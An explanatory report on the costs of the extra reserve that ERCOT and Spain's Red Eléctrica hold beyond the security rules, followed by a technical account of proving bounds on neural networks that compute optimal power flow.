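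Coordinating batteries and flexible demand has more potential to reduce spare capacity. A battery that discharges for a good price at five o'clock may be empty when a shortage comes at seven. In 2024 ERCOT's consultants fixed a software bug that had made simulated batteries operate badly and wasted solar power. With the same plant, simulated energy not supplied fell by about 10% on average. Near the one-in-ten-year reliability standard, ERCOT would need roughly 500 MW of additional turbines, or 0.6% of peak demand, for the same improvement. This is only a rough indication of how much better scheduling would help, because it compares the corrected program with a faulty one and not with how people actually run batteries.

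Flexible demand can replace power plants if it is dependable when electricity is scarce. In its December 2025 auction, PJM raised the share of demand response (users who agree to cut consumption when asked) that it counts as capacity from 69% to 92%, according to its *Review of 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025). This added about 1,800 MW of counted capacity from the roughly 7,900 MW on offer. The increase came from longer hours of availability and a new way of calculating winter demand, without any new controller. Better control might increase the share counted where it is uncertain whether thousands of small devices will respond together. SAGEflex, a project on flexible devices, is studying this kind of problem.

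Texas is taking a simpler approach with its largest users. Under a new state law, they may have to switch to their own backup generators or use less power once ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves (ERCOT, *89th Legislative Session*, 2025). A few large data centres can respond to a phone call or a fixed signal, so much of this flexibility doesn't need sophisticated control either.

The longer a shortage lasts, the less power a battery can supply throughout it. In ERCOT's simulations near the one-in-ten standard, the longest shortage lasted 13 or 14 hours. A battery holding 2,000 MWh can supply 1,000 MW for two hours, or about 150 MW for thirteen.

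## Precaution that operators add beyond the rules

Operators also hold margin that no security rule requires. Its cost is usually hard to estimate because nobody records what the operator would have done with less precaution. But after the Texas storm of February 2021 and the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the local operators became more cautious so abruptly that others could estimate the cost of the change.

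### Texas after the winter storm

ERCOT issues a warning called a Watch when its operating reserves fall below 3,000 MW and it expects them to stay there for half an hour, according to the American Public Power Association. It starts cutting off customers at about 1,500 MW. From 2016 to 2020, reserves were below 3,000 MW for an average of 82 hours a year. After the storm, ERCOT set out to avoid Watches altogether. McDonald and Reimers (2025), in *IMM Comments on 2026 AS Methodology*, call the resulting practice "Conservative Operations". ERCOT now holds more reserve than it used to, and more than any other American grid operator requires, partly by buying it and partly by ordering power stations to start. McDonald and Reimers work for Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, which has criticised the practice for several years.

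Winter Storm Uri is an odd reason for this policy, because a few thousand megawatts of reserve, some of it in stations that would also have frozen, could not have replaced the generating capacity the storm disabled. McDonald and Reimers think it unlikely that Conservative Operations would have prevented what happened. But ERCOT was not entirely free to choose. ERCOT (2022) said that new legislation and direction from state leaders had guided its actions since the storm, including the higher reserves.

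ERCOT raised the reserve it bought a day ahead from about 4,500 MW to 6,500 MW. Utility Dive reported the monitor's estimate that the increase cost customers $300 million to $400 million in the second half of 2021. If the increase lasted all six months, that is $34 to $46 for each extra megawatt held for an hour. This is a lot for standby capacity, probably because buying more reserve raises the price of all of it. In that case, part of the sum is a transfer from customers to suppliers. In 2022 the monitor estimated a further $210 million to $385 million for the first months of the year, according to Utility Dive. A change to the formula that raises prices when reserves run low had added another $475 million by May.

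The estimates for 2023 were much larger. In June, ERCOT introduced ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, a product for plants that can respond within ten minutes. The monitor found that this kept cheap generation idle on hot days and so raised the real-time price of all electricity. By 27 November the added cost had reached about $12.5 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *New Texas Power Rules Raised Costs by $12 Billion, Watchdog Says* (2023). Payments for the product itself were far smaller, at $608 million since June, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT IMM Raises Concerns over Newest Ancillary Service*.

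Most of the $12.5 billion was almost certainly a transfer from buyers to generators. If the new product kept 2,500 MW of cheap plant idle in every hour from early June to 27 November, and the replacement cost $60 more per megawatt-hour to run, the extra generating cost would be about $0.6 billion, or 5% of the monitor's estimate. The rest would come from higher prices. When Texans are using 80,000 MW, a price rise of $1,000 per megawatt-hour transfers $80 million from buyers to generators in one hour, and the price could go as high as $5,000.

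ERCOT replied that the $12 billion was an estimate of what it might have saved by not reserving the capacity if nothing else had changed, not a direct cost. It added that the very hot summer had contributed to the figure. Most of the power companies, consumer advocates and others at the meeting where the monitor presented the figure still endorsed ERCOT's method of buying reserves. Supporters of the new product thought it was a key reason Texas had got through the summer without a major emergency.

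ERCOT has since redesigned its market so that software decides every five minutes which plants supply energy and which hold reserve, making reserved capacity less likely to stand idle during a price spike. The monitor's complaint is now nearly the opposite, with McDonald and Reimers (2026) arguing in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology* that excessive reserves keep energy prices too low, given that Texas relies on high prices during shortages to reward people who build power stations. Too much reserve can therefore cost users money by raising prices or by discouraging investment, depending on the market design.

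### The dispute over the 2026 reserves

For 2026, ERCOT used a simulation to set the amounts of two products, Contingency Reserve and Non-Spinning Reserve, which has to respond within 30 minutes. The simulation generates random power-station failures and forecast errors to find how much reserve ERCOT needs so that the total left falls below a threshold in only one year out of ten. The monitor had proposed this kind of model but disagreed with ERCOT about the settings.

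On 1 August 2025 McDonald and Reimers calculated that ERCOT's settings required an average of 8,304 MW of the two products, but that 3,566 MW was enough to limit the risk of cutting off customers to one year in ten. Three weeks later they sent out lower figures, adjusted to fit the preliminary quantities ERCOT had given them. ERCOT's board received the revised memo along with Mago (2025), *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*, which sets out ERCOT's side.

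| Setting changed from the monitor's base case | Memo of 1 August | Memo of 22 August | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,566 MW | 2,126 MW | – |
| Avoid a Watch instead of power cuts | 5,112 MW | 3,047 MW | 43% |
| Allow for six hours of forecast error instead of one | 5,599 MW | 3,338 MW | 57% |
| Count only the power that batteries can sustain for four hours instead of one | 4,613 MW | 2,750 MW | 29% |
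| All three (ERCOT's settings) | 8,304 MW | 5,108 MW | 133%, later 140% |

The three separate increases sum to 130%, close but not equal to the total. If each change had multiplied the requirement independently, the combined increase would have been 191%. So the gap cannot be split into a fixed share for each setting, and the saving from relaxing one depends on how the others are set.

The threshold is the clearest example. ERCOT uses 3,000 MW or the total of its faster reserves, whichever is higher, because it wants the two slower products to be able to replace all the faster ones after a fault. The total is higher in 67% of hours. With this replacement condition in place, the monitor's first memo gives 5,349 MW for avoiding a Watch and 5,334 MW for avoiding power cuts, a difference of only 15 MW. Mago likewise says that the change would reduce the quantities in only about 1% of hours. The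 43% is available only if ERCOT also gives up the replacement condition.

Mago defends the condition as essential to meeting NERC's standards on frequency. ERCOT can also get less help from outside than most operators, because its grid is not synchronised with its neighbours'. McDonald and Reimers reply that the standards don't require ERCOT to buy enough slower reserve to replace all the faster reserve. The standards allow 90 minutes, after an initial recovery period, to restore the reserves held against a contingency. Batteries provide about 95% of the reserve that continuously corrects frequency, and most qualified batteries are not holding any at a given moment, so the market software can reassign that reserve to other batteries within five minutes. This argument seems good as long as those batteries are charged.

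The longer forecast period matters because the error in forecasting demand, wind and sunshine is nearly twice as large six hours ahead as one hour ahead. McDonald and Reimers consider one hour enough, since high prices should lead owners to start their stations when supply gets tight, and more than 1,500 MW can start within an hour. ERCOT used three hours from 2016 to 2022 without cutting anyone off for lack of this reserve. Mago replies that a shorter period would force ERCOT to order more stations to start.

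Similarly, if ERCOT counts only the power that a battery can sustain for four hours, rather than one, it has to buy more reserve from elsewhere. The four-hour requirement is safer if other power plants are slow to come online, but otherwise one hour is enough.

ERCOT also discounts headroom, the spare capacity at plants that are available but have not sold any reserve. During the day it counts about a quarter of the headroom that was available in the past. The monitor wanted to count all of it, and consumer representatives proposed half. McDonald and Reimers concede that a lower reserve target would lead owners to run fewer plants, which would reduce headroom. Their simulation also appears to be based on the nineteen months from June 2023 to December 2024. That is a short record for estimating a one-in-ten-year risk, and it includes no storm like Uri.

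As a compromise, the monitor proposed a three-hour forecast error, a one-hour battery duration and a threshold based on power cuts. This combination requires 34% more reserve than its base case and has a simulated risk of power cuts close to zero. If Texans want more safety than that, McDonald and Reimers would prefer the state to set a stricter limit on power cuts. Halving the permitted risk to one year in twenty adds only 10% to the reserve in their base case, whereas avoiding a Watch adds 43%.

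The state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), had told ERCOT to keep avoiding Watches for the time being. PUCT's *Review of Ancillary Services in the ERCOT Market* (2024) asked ERCOT to estimate the costs and risks of alternative reserve levels in time for the 2027 decision. The commission approved ERCOT's settings for 2026 on 6 November 2025, according to ERCOT's *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements* (2025). By then the practice, which had started as a precaution after a storm, was part of a method that the commission had approved. RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Hints at Revisiting ERCOT Conservative Operations* reported, however, that the commission was considering ending the practice.

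### An accidental test

ERCOT then spent half a year holding much less reserve than it had intended. In July 2026 it found several errors in its model. With the approved settings, a corrected model would have required about 3,700 MW more reserve in an average hour, according to ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026). ERCOT had noticed no reliability problems from the shortfall.

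If the faulty requirement averaged the 5,108 MW in the monitor's second memo, the correct one was about 8,800 MW. That is close to the 8,304 MW McDonald and Reimers first calculated, before they adjusted their results to match ERCOT's. The first memo was therefore probably better, and the monitor's estimate of what Texas needs is probably closer to 3,566 MW than to 2,126 MW.

McDonald and Reimers point out that there was no Watch in 2026 up to late August, and that reserves never fell below 4,000 MW, despite a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6 GW above the old record. They conclude that ERCOT's model greatly overstates the risk. ERCOT's explanation partly supports them. When forecast errors exceeded what the posted reserves could cover, the difference was made up by headroom, which the model discounts most heavily. ERCOT also says that Non-Spinning Reserve was so cheap that the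 real-time market bought more of it than planned, so the true gap was smaller than 3,700 MW.

Eight months without a Watch is good evidence against a forecast of hundreds of hours of Watch conditions, but much weaker evidence about rare events. If the chance of a Watch had been one in ten for the year, there would have been a 93% chance of getting through eight months without one. Texas was also holding more than the 3,566 MW that the monitor thought sufficient, so nobody has tested that level. And 2026 may have been an easy year. Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low*, attribute the summer's low, stable prices to the growth of solar power and batteries. Those batteries also add headroom, which is a reason to hold less reserve now but does not show that ERCOT held too much in 2021.

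ERCOT asked the commission to let it keep the lower quantities until the end of the year instead of restoring the missing 3,700 MW. It proposed a small increase from September, mainly at night (ERCOT, *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements Update*, 2026). The request suggests that ERCOT did not fully believe the corrected model.

For 2027, ERCOT nevertheless proposed to keep the six-hour forecast error. Mago (2026), in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies*, also expected to keep the full replacement of faster reserves, and described the choice between avoiding a Watch and avoiding power cuts as fundamentally a question for the commission. The monitor urged stakeholders to reject the proposal and preferred milder settings with a three-hour forecast error. According to ERCOT's own tool for comparing scenarios, these would lead to about 19 hours of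 Watch conditions a year and no power cuts. The commission's vote was due in November or December 2026.

A larger improvement may come in 2028, when ERCOT (2026) plans to start setting reserves dynamically, closer to the day of use. It now sets them a year ahead, with one quantity for each hour of the day in each month, so a calm March day gets the same reserves as a stormy one.

### Orders to start power stations

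Engineers also add precaution in daily operation. If power station owners' plans leave too little capacity for the coming hours, ERCOT can order a station to start. It calls this order a reliability unit commitment. After the storm, ERCOT issued these orders far more often and further in advance. McDonald and Reimers estimate that the orders have been roughly ten times as common since 2022 as they were before.

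ERCOT increased its reserve purchases in 2022 partly to reduce the number of orders it gave, but the orders have stayed frequent. McDonald and Reimers argue that larger purchases lead to more orders, because the software that recommends the orders checks whether there is enough capacity to meet the reserve plan, and a larger plan is harder to meet. ERCOT instead expects that smaller purchases would lead to more orders. Both effects probably exist. The history doesn't show which is larger, because ERCOT also became more determined to avoid a Watch in the same period.

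Early orders are wasteful because most of them turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that at noon there is a 10% chance of a shortage in the evening, and that a station needs six hours to start. The operator has to give the order at noon, so over ten such days it pays for ten starts and, on average, needs one. If each start costs $50,000 more than the station earns, the operator spends $500,000 to get the one it needs. With a station that starts in an hour, the operator can wait until five o'clock. By then the forecast may have ruled out a shortage on eight of the ten days, so the same protection takes two starts and costs $100,000. An engineer who made decisions faster would not reduce the waste, because it comes from the time the station takes to start.

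### Spain after the blackout

A loss of voltage control was central to the blackout of 28 April 2025, which affected more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. Two days later the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, began "reinforced" scheduling, which keeps more gas-fired plants running than would run on market results alone. A large spinning generator can raise or lower the voltage nearby, but only while it is running. Red Eléctrica therefore pays gas plants to run at times when cheaper solar or wind power could meet demand, much as Britain has paid gas plants to run for their inertia.

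From May to October 2025, reinforced scheduling cost €422 million, or 2.34% of the total cost of the electricity system, according to Red Eléctrica's *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs*. For a household using 300 kWh a month, it came to about 3 cents a day in October. By the end of April 2026 the total had reached €711 million, or 2% of system costs, according to *Red Eléctrica unveils a new suite of measures*, from the operator's parent company, Redeia. The average cost therefore fell from about €70 million a month in the first half-year to €48 million in the second, which may be because higher winter demand kept more gas plants running anyway.

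*Why your Spanish electricity bill just jumped 58%* (Urbancsek, 2026) reported that industry estimates ran to more than €1 billion in March 2026, when Redeia's own figure was €516 million. The difference depends on how much of the spending since the blackout is counted as extra, because Red Eléctrica was already paying plants to control voltage before then. Red Eléctrica reasonably rejects direct comparisons with 2024 because the grid has changed, but this leaves outsiders with little to check the official figure against.

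Urbancsek also reports that higher gas prices raised the cost of some of these adjustments from about €143 to €227 per megawatt-hour, adding €103 million in less than two weeks. That would be more than a third of the cost Redeia attributes to reinforced scheduling from November to April, but the €103 million probably covers every adjustment Red Eléctrica made for technical reasons, not only those made under reinforced scheduling.

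Whether the precaution is worth €711 million a year depends on how many blackouts it prevents and what each would cost. The lowest blackout cost in the table below, €1.6 billion, is about 0.1% of Spain's annual output. The middle figure is based on assuming that 25,000 MW of demand goes without supply for eight hours and that each megawatt-hour not supplied is worth €20,000.

| Damage from one blackout | Blackouts prevented per year to break even | Equivalent to one every |
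|---|---|---|
| €1.6 billion | 0.44 | 2.3 years |
| €4 billion | 0.18 | 5.6 years |
| €10 billion | 0.07 | 14 years |

Reinforced scheduling can only prevent blackouts that would otherwise happen. Redeia itself calls the April 2025 blackout unprecedented, and it is hard to believe that Spain would have had another every two or three years without the policy. Keeping the policy indefinitely looks like poor value if a blackout costs €1.6 billion, but it could be reasonable if one costs €10 billion.

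The comparison leaves out several things. Some of the €711 million is profit for gas plants, which is a transfer rather than a cost to society. If half of it were profit, the number of blackouts the spending must prevent to justify itself would also halve. The extra gas plants may also prevent smaller failures. A national blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment, which output figures don't capture. However, the extra gas plants may not prevent every blackout of this kind.

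A month of reinforced scheduling has cost about €59 million on average. If a blackout costs €4 billion, that is worth paying when it lowers the chance of a blackout that month by at least 1.5 percentage points. In May 2025, when nobody yet understood the cause of the blackout, an operator could reasonably have believed the reduction was that large. The case is weaker a year later, with official reports published and new voltage rules partly in force. But users pay for the gas, and Red Eléctrica, which faces disciplinary proceedings from the Spanish regulator over the blackout, would take much of the blame for a second one.

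### What a better controller could change

Most of this precaution comes from policy, slow power stations, or doubt about how other people's equipment will behave. Very little of it exists because control-room engineers react slowly.

| Precaution | Main reason for it | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas avoids a Watch, not just power cuts | Policy | A different decision by the commission |
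| Texas holds enough slower reserve to replace all its faster reserve | Doubt about how soon other plant would take over | Evidence from the five-minute market; dependable automatic replacement |
| Texas allows for six hours of forecast error | Slow power stations; doubt that owners will start them in time | Better forecasts; more batteries and fast plant |
| Texas counts batteries at the power they can sustain for four hours | Doubt about when other plant would relieve them | Faster plant; better management of stored energy |
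| Texas orders stations to start hours ahead | Slow power stations; the policy of meeting the full reserve plan | Faster plant; a smaller reserve plan |
| Spain keeps extra gas plant running | Too little dependable voltage control from other plant | Automatic voltage control at more solar and wind farms |

A controller that kept reserves above 3,000 MW more cheaply would reduce what Texans pay to avoid a Watch, which is a warning, but it would not change the decision to avoid one.

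Better control could have more effect on the forecast setting. If batteries and flexible demand responded dependably enough for ERCOT to allow for only three hours of forecast error, the requirement in the monitor's first memo would fall from 5,599 MW to 4,767 MW, with the other settings at the monitor's values. A proof that the response would work might help persuade ERCOT. However, the monitor wants the same change now, without a new controller, and points out that ERCOT used three hours in earlier years.

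Spain is the more promising case because automatic equipment can control voltage in place of the gas plants. A rule approved in June 2025 lets more plants adjust voltage to a target set by the operator. By the end of April 2026, plants with 14.5 GW of capacity were doing so, including 6 GW of renewable generation. They use conventional control, without neural networks. Red Eléctrica intends to continue reinforced scheduling until the remaining measures are in force, engineers fully understand the abnormal oscillation that preceded the blackout, and plant owners comply with the voltage rules. A mathematical proof about a controller might help with the oscillation once someone has an accurate model of it, but would not affect whether owners comply.

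## Proving limits on a neural network that sets power flows

Much of the research on verified neural networks for power grids concerns optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. The dispatch problem described earlier is a simplified version of it. A trained neural network can approximate the answer thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, and for some of these networks researchers can now prove an upper bound on how far the settings could exceed a limit. But most of the proofs cover only the intact grid, without the N-1 rule, and the bounds are often too large for an operator to accept.

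### Speed and its risks

The full calculation for alternating current (AC) includes voltage and losses, which make the equations nonlinear and slow to solve. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four test grids. Their faster design produced complete grid states between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver. If the solver took one second per case, it would need about 15 hours for 55,000 combinations of demand, while a network 6,780 times as fast would need about eight seconds. An operator could then check many more forecasts and contingencies before choosing a schedule. The comparison used PyPower, a free Python package, so the advantage over a fast commercial solver is probably smaller.

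When no schedule can satisfy the limits, a conventional solver normally reports failure. A neural network gives an answer for any input, and nothing in the answer shows whether it breaks a limit. Training brings the network's answers close to a solver's on thousands of examples, but it does not control the answers for inputs between those examples. Testing can't cover all of those inputs either. The largest grid that Giraud and colleagues used has 503 separate loads, and trying every combination of just two levels per load would take more than 10¹⁵¹ tests.

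### How the proof works

Most of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes y = max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer plus a constant. So a unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and this makes an exact proof possible:

1. State the range of inputs, for example every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum.
2. For each unit, find a lowest value l and a highest value u that x can take. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which carries the input ranges through the network one layer at a time.
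3. Replace each unit with inequalities. If l is at least zero, then y = x, and if u is at most zero, then y = 0. Otherwise, add a variable z that can only be 0 or 1, and require

   y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

4. Add the grid equations that convert the network's outputs into line flows.
5. Have a solver find the input that maximises the violation, meaning the amount by which a flow or a generator exceeds its limit.

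The four inequalities reproduce the unit exactly. When z is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then allows only x ≤ 0. When z is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x, and the first then allows only x ≥ 0. The fifth step gives a certified worst case, because no input in the stated range can produce a larger violation. The largest violation seen in tests is an observed worst case, which cannot exceed the certified one.

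The two parallel lines from the earlier examples show how far apart these can be. With preventive action alone, the N-1 rule lets the region export 1,000 MW. Suppose the city's demand d varies between 600 and 1,400 MW. The cheapest secure export is then d up to 1,000 MW, and 1,000 MW at any higher demand. Suppose that a network with a single unit has learned nearly the right rule:

export = d − 1.1 × max(0, d − 1,020)

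An engineer tests the neural network at demands of 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 MW. The exports are 600, 800, 1,000, 1,002 and 982 MW, so the observed worst case is 2 MW over the 1,000 MW limit.

For the proof, x is d − 1,020, which lies between l = −420 and u = 380. With z = 0, the export equals the demand, which is at most 1,020 MW. With z = 1, the demand is at least 1,020 MW and the export is 1,122 − 0.1d, which is also at most 1,020 MW. The certified worst case is therefore 20 MW, ten times what the tests found. If one line failed when demand was 1,020 MW, the other would have to carry all 1,020 MW.

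With one load, an engineer could test every megawatt. The method is useful because it also works with hundreds of loads, although it gets slow. Each unit in the neural network that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 150 such units give up to 2¹⁵⁰ cases. Solvers rule out large groups of cases at once, but the time can still grow very quickly with the size of the neural network.

### Certified labels for safe and unsafe states

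*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced this method to power systems. Its networks labelled grid states as safe or unsafe under the N-1 rule, rather than choosing generator settings. Such networks are useful for screening many states quickly. On a 14-node grid, checking a state's power flows and stability after each contingency took 0.22 seconds, while the network took 0.00007 seconds.

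The proofs give the largest region around a chosen state in which the network's label cannot change. On a 9-node grid, one network's certified "safe" region around the lowest-output state was slightly larger than the region that was actually safe. The proof was correct because it concerned only the network's label, but an operator who took it as a proof about the grid would have accepted some unsafe states.

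These networks learned the N-1 rule only from examples, and they sometimes labelled grid states wrongly. On a 162-node grid, with a simplified model of power flow and 24 possible line failures, a network labelled 11 of 1,493 unsafe test states as safe. With full AC physics, five possible line failures and uncertain wind and demand, another network labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test states as safe, or 4.4%. An operator might use such a network to decide which states to study first, but not to approve them.

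Verification also helped find mistakes. On the 9-node grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched for cases in which a small change in the input wrongly changed the label. They added 1,152 of these cases to the training examples, and accuracy on new states rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

They also sped up the proofs by setting 80% of a network's weights to zero and retraining the rest. On the 9-node grid, this lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and made one proof 150 to 500 times as fast. For the simpler 162-node problem, the solver still had no answer after 50 minutes with the original network, but it found one with the sparser network.

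### The first bounds on violations

A year later, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied the method to networks that choose generator settings. They used the DC approximation, a simplified model of AC grids that leaves out voltage and losses. Because the model is linear, the line flows fit directly into the inequalities.

They studied seven test grids with between 9 and 300 nodes. For each grid they solved 100,000 examples, with every load varying independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and trained five networks of 150 units. The table gives average results for four of the grids. The observed figures come from all 100,000 examples, including those used in training.

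| Grid | Total maximum load | Generator violation, observed | Generator violation, certified | Line violation, observed | Line violation, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 6,254 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW | 37 MW | 120 MW |
| 57 nodes | 1,251 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 nodes | 4,242 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 nodes | 23,526 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

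Over all seven grids, the certified worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst case observed in testing. The largest ratio was 32.7, for lines on the 118-node grid. The worst overload in 100,000 examples there was 16 MW, but some combination of loads produces one of 511 MW. The solver found the exact maximum, so these gaps exist because testing missed the worst cases, not because the bound was cautious. On the 57-node grid, the same calculation proved that no combination of loads in the range overloads a line.

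These results are not quite proofs for the whole range of loads. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that had always been on, or always off, in the examples, which was more than half of all units. The calculation does not cover any load combination that would switch one of these units, so the true worst cases could be even higher.

The worst inputs lay at the edges of the range of loads. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range from 60–100% of maximum load to 68–92%, every certified worst case they examined on three of the grids fell below a fifth of its original value. They therefore suggest training a network on a wider range of loads than it will be used on. This is easy if a solver can find valid schedules in the wider range, but they did not go above 100% of maximum load because there was often no schedule that met the limits.

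They also bounded the extra cost of the networks' schedules on the five smaller grids. The largest bound was 3.8% of the cost of running the grid at full load. This calculation is harder because the solver has to compare the network's answer with the best possible answer for every input. On the 162-node and 300-node grids, the solver did not finish within three hours.

### Verifiers that run on graphics processors

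Exact encoding gets too slow for large networks, so newer verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and tighten them only where necessary. In the example with one unit, interval arithmetic treats d and y as unrelated, with d anywhere up to 1,400 and y anywhere from 0 to 380, so it proves only that the export is at most 1,400 MW. That bound is correct but too loose to be useful to an operator, because it leaves open a violation of up to 400 MW.

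A better bound uses the fact that max(0, x) is never less than αx, for any α between 0 and 1. The export is then at most

d − 1.1α(d − 1,020)

With α = 1, the bound is at most 1,062 MW over the whole range of demand, so the certified violation falls from 400 MW to 62 MW. With α = 1/1.1, the terms in d cancel and the bound is exactly 1,020 MW. A computer can find the best α for each unit by adjusting it in many small steps. If the bound is still too loose, the computer splits the problem, for instance into demands below and above 1,020 MW, and bounds each part separately.

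α,β-CROWN, the verifier that many of these researchers use, works essentially this way. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of parts of the input range at once on a graphics processor.

Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, adapted it to a 300-node grid, again with the DC approximation. Their network had 1,000 units, and each load could vary by 25% in either direction. They wanted to check all 68 generator limits together, so they added layers to the network that calculate the smallest remaining margin. These layers use the identity

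min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

which turns a comparison of two margins into one more ReLU. α,β-CROWN then finished the hardest proof in 18 seconds, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had not finished after an hour.

That proof held only after Chevalier and colleagues had raised every generator limit by 20%. At the actual limits, and at limits 10% higher, the verifier found loads for which the neural network violated a limit. The speed was an advance, but this network was not safe to use.

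Since 2023, an annual contest between verifiers has also included AC power-flow problems (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). In each problem, verifiers check whether a network's answer can break a limit on power balance, line flow, generator output or voltage by more than a set tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems. In 62 of them it proved that the violation stayed within tolerance, and in the other six it found loads for which the violation exceeded it. The designers had chosen tolerances at which a simple search found no violations, so ordinary testing could easily have missed these six mistakes.

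The contest problems are easier than the ones an operator needs to solve. Their loads vary around a single known pattern, whereas an operator needs a proof for the full range of conditions in which the network will run. None of the four kinds of limit involves the loss of equipment.

Verifiers can be wrong too. On the main set of problems, which includes many outside power systems, α,β-CROWN gave over 3,000 correct results and one incorrect one. NeuralSAT, another established tool, had 94 results marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would be a sensible condition for use on a grid. With such proofs, it would also matter less who wrote the verifier. Vibecheck, which came second and solved 66 of the power-flow problems, was written by an AI system from instructions in ordinary language.

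### Building the bound into training

Verification after training can show that a network is unsafe, but it doesn't make the network safer. During training, Giraud and colleagues calculated a certified bound on the violations and added it to the penalty that training tries to reduce. This penalty covers every load in the range, whereas an ordinary one counts violations only at the sampled loads. They used the fast version of the bound for training and the full α,β-CROWN method for the final check.

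AC physics makes this harder because power is a product of voltage and current. If x is at least X and y is at least Y, then (x − X)(y − Y) cannot be negative, and so

xy ≥ Xy + Yx − XY

The right-hand side is linear, so a verifier can use it in place of the product. Three similar inequalities come from the other combinations of upper and lower limits. The gap between these bounds and the true product shrinks as the ranges of x and y narrow. Giraud and colleagues therefore added the penalties for voltage and line current early in training and the penalties for generator output later, once the first two had narrowed the ranges.

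They tried two designs. A "power network" predicts the output and voltage of each generator, and a conventional solver then works out the rest of the grid's state. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every node, and a formula then gives the flows. The table gives results for the voltage network on the largest grid, which has 793 nodes and a nominal load of 13,218 MW. The megawatt figures assume the 100 MW base customary for such test grids.

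| Voltage network, 793 nodes | Ordinary training | Training with certified bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generator violation, observed | 75 MW | 76 MW |
| Generator violation, certified | 382,000 MW | 466 MW |
| Voltage violation, observed | 1% of nominal | 5% of nominal |
| Voltage violation, certified | 5,300% of nominal | 35% of nominal |
| Training time | 20 hours | 28 hours |

The certified generator violation fell by a factor of about 800, but the observed one didn't change. The original certified figure of 382,000 MW is 29 times the grid's whole load, a bound so loose that an operator could learn almost nothing about the network from it. Much of the improvement came from training the network to be easier to bound. That is valuable, because a network can't be certified without a usable bound. But the table does not show that the network became safer, and its voltage errors in the tests got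 worse.

Even the improved bounds are too large for practical use, since a voltage 35% outside its permitted band would be an emergency on any transmission grid. The bounds still overstate the worst violations to some extent. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of loads, the power network's certified violations nearly disappeared, but the voltage network's stayed large even in very small ranges. They attribute the persistent voltage violations to the nonlinear formulas and to the verifier's time limit, which was five minutes for the larger grids.

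On the smallest grid, which has 57 nodes, the new training reduced the certified line overload to zero, so no combination of loads in the range can produce voltages that imply an overloaded line. On the other three grids, the certified line overload fell by at least a factor of seven. Giraud and colleagues calculated a bound for every operational constraint on grids of up to 793 nodes. They describe this as verifying all the constraints, but most of the bounds still allow a violation.

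Certified training had a mixed effect on cost. The power networks' costs stayed as close to the solver's as before. For the voltage networks, the match with the solver's cost fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-node grid but rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-node grid. The 4.2% difference on the 300-node grid, if it is all extra cost, is about ten times the 0.4% that Cometa and colleagues saved by switching lines on their 118-substation network. A faster schedule is worth little if it is that much more expensive, but an operator could instead give the neural network's answer to a conventional solver as a starting point.

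The more serious problem is that the voltage network's answers do not quite match the demand they are meant to serve. On the 793-node grid, the voltages it predicted after certified training implied a total demand with an error of 1.3%, but the match at individual nodes averaged only 84.9%, down from 89.5% with ordinary training. If an operator sent the corresponding settings to the generators, the grid would settle into a different state from the predicted one, which is the state the proof covers.

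The power network avoids this mismatch because a conventional solver calculates the state the grid would actually reach. But the solver works by repeated approximation, which the verifier cannot analyze, so Giraud and colleagues could certify only the generators' output and voltage. They had to choose between a proof that covers line flows and a network whose outputs satisfy the physical equations exactly.

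### Correcting the answer or tightening the limits

Another approach is to correct the network's mistakes before anyone acts on its answer. Projection does this by replacing the answer with the nearest one that meets every limit. In the two-line example, it would leave every answer within the limit unchanged and reduce an export of 1,020 MW to 1,000 MW, which is also the best answer.

Under the DC approximation, the set of safe schedules has flat sides and no gaps, so a solver can reliably find the safe schedule nearest to the neural network's output. Chevalier and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for controllers on local power networks. But the solver has to satisfy the same limits as in ordinary dispatch. Under the N-1 rule, a grid of 1,000 lines has almost two million of these limits, so correcting the output could use up much of the time the neural network saved. With full AC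 physics, the set of safe states can have hollows or gaps, and a solver may stop at a poor answer or find none.

Giraud and colleagues suggest a simpler correction for generators, which is to cap each one's output at its limit. But if the network set one power station's output 466 MW above its limit, other stations would have to supply that power, and the line flows would change. A proof about the network's original answer would not cover the new flows.

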